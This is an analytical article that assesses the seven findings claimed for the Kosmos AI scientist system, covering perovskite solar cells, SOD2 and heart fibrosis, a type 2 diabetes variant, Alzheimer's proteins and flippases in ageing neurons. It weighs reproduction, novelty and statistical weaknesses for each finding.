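Besides the three reproductions of human work, Rodriques and Hinks present four discoveries as new contributions to the literature. But in the technical report, Mitchener and colleagues class only the last of those four, about flippases, as a discovery that human researchers had not made. They class two of the others as extra support for existing discoveries and one as a new method.

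| Subject | What Kosmos concluded | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Cooled mouse brains | Cells recycle nucleotides | Reproduced; mechanism unproven |
| Solar cells | Humidity during heating matters most | Reproduced, with one small new finding |
| Neuron connectivity | Connection counts are log-normal | Mostly reproduced, with some errors |
| Heart fibrosis | SOD2 in the blood may reduce it | Sound statistics; modest novelty; cause unproven |
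| Type 2 diabetes | A variant protects people through the gene SSR1 | Link plausible; direction doubtful |
| Alzheimer's disease | Some proteins decline after tau builds up | Decline supported; timing tentative |
| Ageing neurons | Loss of flippases exposes neurons to attack | Gene pattern supported; mechanism untested |

### The three reproductions

In the brain-cooling study, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis activated neurons that regulate body temperature in mice. They let six mice cool, kept five warm and used six others as controls. From measurements of small molecules in the brains, Kosmos identified nucleotide metabolism, which supplies the building blocks of DNA and RNA, as the most altered process. Some raw materials for nucleotides had become scarcer and some finished nucleotides more abundant, so Kosmos inferred that cells were recycling nucleotides, which takes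 less energy than making new ones.

The original researchers had reached the same view. Nine of Kosmos's top 15 molecules matched theirs, and the estimated changes in the top 15 were almost identical (R² = 0.998). Because both analyses used the same data, the second figure mainly shows that Kosmos did the arithmetic correctly. The original researchers had only suggested that recycling could help, and neither analysis proved that it protects the brain. Kosmos also tried to rule out the production of new nucleotides, but Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that it could not do so because the data covered amounts at one moment, not rates.

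The solar-cell run used data from Buonassisi and his collaborators on perovskites, a class of light-absorbing crystals. To make a cell, they spin a solution into a thin film and then anneal (heat) it. Kosmos found that humidity during annealing had the largest effect on efficiency, and that devices failed above about 60 grams of water per cubic metre of air. The original study showed the same pattern, with more emphasis on how the conditions interact. The threshold is specific to their equipment. Air at 25°C can hold only about 23 grams per cubic metre, so ordinary room air would not reach it.

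Kosmos also found that cells produced less current when there was more solvent vapour during spinning, a relationship the original study had not reported. The researchers later confirmed it in a subset of the devices.

This run's prompt included a warning about an earlier mistake involving the fill factor, one of three quantities that researchers multiply to calculate a cell's efficiency. Kosmos had to use the values in a summary table if its own disagreed, unless it could explain the difference. Without that instruction, the same mistake could have distorted the efficiency figures that Kosmos was trying to explain.

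For the third reproduction, Kosmos received measurements of neurons from eight brain maps covering five species. It found that the numbers of synapses and partner neurons follow log-normal distributions, meaning their logarithms form a bell curve. Such distributions can arise when many random factors multiply, and Kosmos proposed that multiplicative processes shape developing neurons. A preprint co-written by Dániel Barabási had already reached these conclusions.

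Kosmos's results matched the preprint less closely in this case. Kosmos found that synapse count scales with a neuron's length as a power law in seven of the eight datasets, while the preprint reported this in all eight. The averages of Kosmos's fitted curves correlated with the published values at 0.77 for synapses and 0.46 for partner neurons. The researchers had excluded two datasets from each comparison because the fitting software returned nonsensical values. With at most six points left, a correlation of 0.46 could easily be due to chance. Kosmos also misread a statistical test and rejected the idea that the species share one distribution, although its own plots showed the rescaled data falling on a single curve.

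This February 2025 preprint is the one that Kosmos's models may have seen in training. Kosmos's literature agent could also have found it, but did not open it during the run. As a control, the team reran Kosmos with models whose training ended before the preprint appeared, and Kosmos again found the log-normal distributions and the scaling. This is good evidence against memorisation, although Mitchener and colleagues do not name the older models or say whether the rerun also proposed multiplicative growth. The prompt did give Kosmos some direction, with a statement that established network models had given conflicting results and a request to consider how neurons develop.

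In all three cases, a scientist who had co-authored the original study helped evaluate Kosmos's result. These scientists knew the work best but were not independent judges of how closely Kosmos had matched it.

### SOD2 and heart fibrosis

SOD2 is an enzyme that protects cells from a reactive form of oxygen. Kosmos concluded that higher blood levels of SOD2 may reduce fibrosis, a build-up of scar-like tissue, in the heart muscle. The measure of fibrosis was T1 time, a magnetic resonance imaging measurement that is longer when the heart muscle is scarred or swollen.

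The method was Mendelian randomization, which treats inheritance as a natural experiment. Some people carry genetic variants near the SOD2 gene that raise the amount of SOD2 in their blood. They got those variants by chance at conception, so neither their habits nor an existing heart condition can explain why they have them. If carriers also tend to have shorter T1 times, that is evidence that SOD2 affects the heart. For a single variant, the calculation is:

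estimated effect of SOD2 on T1 = variant's effect on T1 ÷ variant's effect on SOD2

For example, if a variant raised SOD2 by 0.5 units and lowered T1 by 0.1 units, the estimate would be −0.2. With several variants, the standard method averages these ratios and gives more weight to the more precise ones.

Kosmos's estimate was −0.231, and a human analysis of the same data gave −0.258. In each analysis, 32 proteins passed a strict significance threshold, and 31 of them were the same. The estimates for those 31 correlated almost perfectly (r = 0.9991). Kosmos ran this part of the analysis well, but the human analysis used the same data and general method, so it would share any flaws in them.

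One common problem is that people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together. One variant might change the level of SOD2 while its neighbour affects the heart through a different gene. A colocalization analysis addresses this by estimating the probability that a single variant causes both effects.

Kosmos's colocalization analysis failed. The data file stored many very small p-values as zero, so Kosmos treated thousands of variants as the strongest signal in their region. It also mismatched columns when merging tables and lacked some values the software needed. Kosmos moved on to fine-mapping, which narrows a region to the variants most likely to matter, without repairing the analysis. Fine-mapping put the probability of a shared variant at almost 1, as did the human analysis, so the failed step does not undermine the result. But a shared variant does not prove that SOD2 is the cause,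 because one variant can affect SOD2 and the heart separately.

The evidence is weaker for Kosmos's proposed mechanism, in which a variant in the SOD2 gene disrupts the binding site of a microRNA, a short RNA molecule that can suppress a gene. Mitchener and colleagues found no predicted site for that microRNA at that position in current databases. Earlier research had shown that the microRNA binds to this part of SOD2's RNA, but not exactly where. It is also unclear whether SOD2 in the blood affects the heart, since most of the evidence concerns its role inside the cells of mice. Mitchener and colleagues consider an effect plausible because related enzymes are active in the blood.

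The Kosmos paper describes its SOD2 result as an advance on an earlier study that reported a correlation between SOD2 and fibrosis but not causation. This understates how close the earlier study came to Kosmos's result. It was a genetic study that linked 11 regions of the genome to T1 time and implicated SOD2 among other genes. Kosmos used that study's T1 results in its own analysis. It took a useful but small further step by connecting the known genetic signal to the amount of SOD2 in the blood and estimating the direction of the effect.

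People also chose the approach, since the prompt asked for Mendelian randomization, colocalization and fine-mapping and named software packages for each. Shriya Reddy, a co-author of the technical report, and her colleagues were already preparing a paper that applied Mendelian randomization to the same question. Mitchener and colleagues disclose both facts but do not say whether Reddy's group had singled out SOD2 before the Kosmos run. If it had, the SOD2 finding would be a fourth reproduction.

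### A variant that protects against type 2 diabetes

Geneticists have linked many variants to type 2 diabetes without knowing how most of them act. Kosmos received data on 7,925 variants and proposed a mechanism for one, rs9379084, whose less common form is associated with a lower risk. It suggested that this form changes how ATF3, a regulatory protein, binds to DNA in the pancreas, and so alters the activity of a nearby gene, SSR1.

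To choose the variant, Kosmos gave each one a score:

score = probability that the variant is causal × (1 + concordance + experimental evidence)

Concordance counts how many of three types of data agree with the variant's effect on diabetes. Experimental evidence can add one point for a predicted change in protein binding and another if laboratory data show a protein binding at the variant's position. The maximum score under this formula is 6, which rs9379084 received.

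Mitchener and colleagues write that Kosmos created this ranking "without explicit instruction". However, the prompt included instructions to rank variants by agreement across data types, consistent direction of effect, laboratory evidence of binding and biological relevance, including the probability of causality. Kosmos turned these criteria into a formula.

The evidence offered for the ranking is also partly circular. Variants in the top fifth of scores were 3.3 times as likely to have laboratory evidence of binding as those in the bottom fifth, but variants with that evidence receive an extra point, so the scoring itself produced some of the difference.

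The link to ATF3 is weak as well. Kosmos tested five genes near the variant against several databases and found one significant match, which covered two of the genes (p = 0.042). Several tests can easily produce a result like that by chance, and the data came from an immune cell line, not pancreatic cells.

The link between the variant and SSR1 has better support. A map of gene regulation in the pancreas predicts that the variant lies in a stretch of DNA that controls SSR1 and another gene, RREB1. In a separate genetic analysis, SSR1 was the only gene in the region whose predicted activity was strongly associated with diabetes.

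But the direction of the effect may be wrong. The prompt told Kosmos to favour mechanisms in which the protective form of a variant lowers a gene's output, and that pattern raises the score. The studies Mitchener and colleagues cite in support found that cells and animals with too little SSR1 protein have trouble making insulin, which would be expected to raise diabetes risk. The association in the separate genetic analysis also has a negative sign (Z = −7.2). By the usual convention, this means that more SSR1 activity goes with a lower risk, although Mitchener and colleagues interpret it the other way. The variant also changes the RREB1 protein, which could explain the variant's effect without SSR1.

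### The timing of protein changes in Alzheimer's disease

In Alzheimer's disease, the protein tau forms tangles inside neurons. Kosmos received protein measurements from small pools of neurons taken from ten people with the disease. The researchers had already ordered the samples along a "pseudotime" scale, which uses tau build-up as a stand-in for the disease's progress.

Kosmos found that proteins of the extracellular matrix, the material around cells, were less abundant in the later samples. Human analysts had already found this in the same data. To work out when the decline began, Kosmos averaged ten of these proteins and fitted a line whose slope could change at one point. That line fitted better than a straight one (p = 0.017), and its slope changed at 0.58. Neurons become tau-positive at around 0.5 on the same scale, which suggests that the decline begins after tau builds up.

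The evidence that the decline happens is stronger than the evidence for when it starts. Edison's data analysis agent confirmed the claim in all five repeat analyses, but the team had told it which proteins to use and where to expect the change. In a separate dataset, neurons with tangles had lower activity in the matching genes than neurons without them, but that comparison has no timeline and so cannot confirm when the decline starts. The pseudotime scale is also inferred from tissue at different stages, since nobody followed the same neurons over time.

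The new method was a modest step. Kosmos was asked for a sequence of events, but chose the technique itself. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that the technique is common in data science, but believe that nobody had used it to study molecular events along a cellular timeline. But biologists had already done something very similar with Trendy, a 2018 software package that fits such lines to gene-activity data from ordered samples. People also contributed more to this report than to the others, because the final version was built from titles and summaries that the team had written.

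### Flippases in ageing neurons

The flippase result is the strongest candidate for a discovery of Kosmos's own. It concerns the entorhinal cortex, a brain region involved in memory and one of the first to develop tau tangles. Mathieu Bourdenx of University College London and his colleagues had measured gene activity in individual cell nuclei from mice of different ages. They asked Kosmos to compare entorhinal neurons with more resilient neurons elsewhere in the cortex.

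The prompt was more specific than Edison later implied. White and colleagues give the question as "why is the entorhinal cortex uniquely vulnerable to aging", but the actual prompt named the types of neuron to compare and included questions about gene regulation and the tendency to accumulate proteins. It did not mention flippases or the immune system, so Kosmos found that line of inquiry itself.

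Kosmos began with Atp10a, a gene that was more active in old entorhinal neurons than in the resilient ones. It encodes a flippase, an enzyme that moves lipids from the outer to the inner side of a cell's membrane. Atp10a became less active in entorhinal neurons with age, so Kosmos checked whether other flippases compensated, and found that nine others had also become less active.

From this, Kosmos proposed that with fewer flippases, more of a lipid called phosphatidylserine would stay on the outside of the neuron, where it acts as an "eat me" signal to microglia, the brain's immune cells. Kosmos also found that genes that help microglia detect this signal and engulf cells became more active with age. Scientists already knew about the signal, but the idea that it explains why entorhinal neurons are vulnerable was new.

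To check the claim, Mitchener and colleagues had Edison's data analysis agent test it five times on each of three datasets. All five analyses of the original data supported it, as did all five of a separate mouse dataset, though the changes there were smaller. Four of the five analyses of a human dataset also supported it. The two additional datasets came from other research groups, so they do test whether the pattern appears elsewhere. But the analyst was not independent, because it was the same kind of agent that performs the analyses inside Kosmos, and its prompt described the expected result. The five analyses of each dataset also reused the same data, so they don't count as separate experiments. The one human analysis that did not support the claim suggests that the human result depends partly on how the analyst handles the data.

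The most interesting evidence is that flippase activity was lower in entorhinal neurons from people at an early stage of tau pathology than in those from people whose cortex was still free of it. A frontal region that the disease reaches later did not show this difference. This fits the idea that flippases have something to do with where the disease starts. It does not show that flippase loss comes before tau pathology, because the samples came from different people and tau was already present in the people with lower activity.

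All three datasets measure gene activity, so none shows that the neurons had more phosphatidylserine on their surface or that microglia were eating them. Atp10a also fits the proposed mechanism less well, because it was still more active in old entorhinal neurons than in the resilient ones, and its enzyme is known mainly for moving a different lipid, phosphatidylcholine. The mechanism therefore depends on the other flippases. A laboratory could test it by measuring phosphatidylserine on the neurons and checking whether restoring flippases helps them survive.

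### Ratings of novelty and later tests

In the survey that produced the six-month figure, Edison also asked scientists how novel Kosmos's findings were. For 20-cycle runs, their ratings ranged from moderately to completely novel. But the scientists rated only findings they had already picked out as valuable, so the ratings are weak evidence of how novel a typical finding is. Mitchener and colleagues also do not report how many runs they considered before choosing the seven discoveries.

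Mitchener and colleagues reported that, besides the laboratory tests of the flippase result, experiments on the SOD2 predictions were under way at launch. White and colleagues give no results from either in their May 2026 account of the rebuilt Kosmos. Nusrat and Nusrat's outside audit covered other hypotheses, so it does not help settle whether these seven were correct.

At launch, the collaborating scientists were preparing three related papers: Reddy's on the heart, one by Martha Foiani and colleagues on Alzheimer's disease, and one by Bourdenx and colleagues on ageing. The last two matter most for checking Kosmos, because the scientists planned to release the underlying data with them. At launch, outsiders could read Kosmos's code for the Alzheimer's and flippase results but could not run it on the original data. They could repeat the SOD2 and diabetes analyses, which used public datasets.
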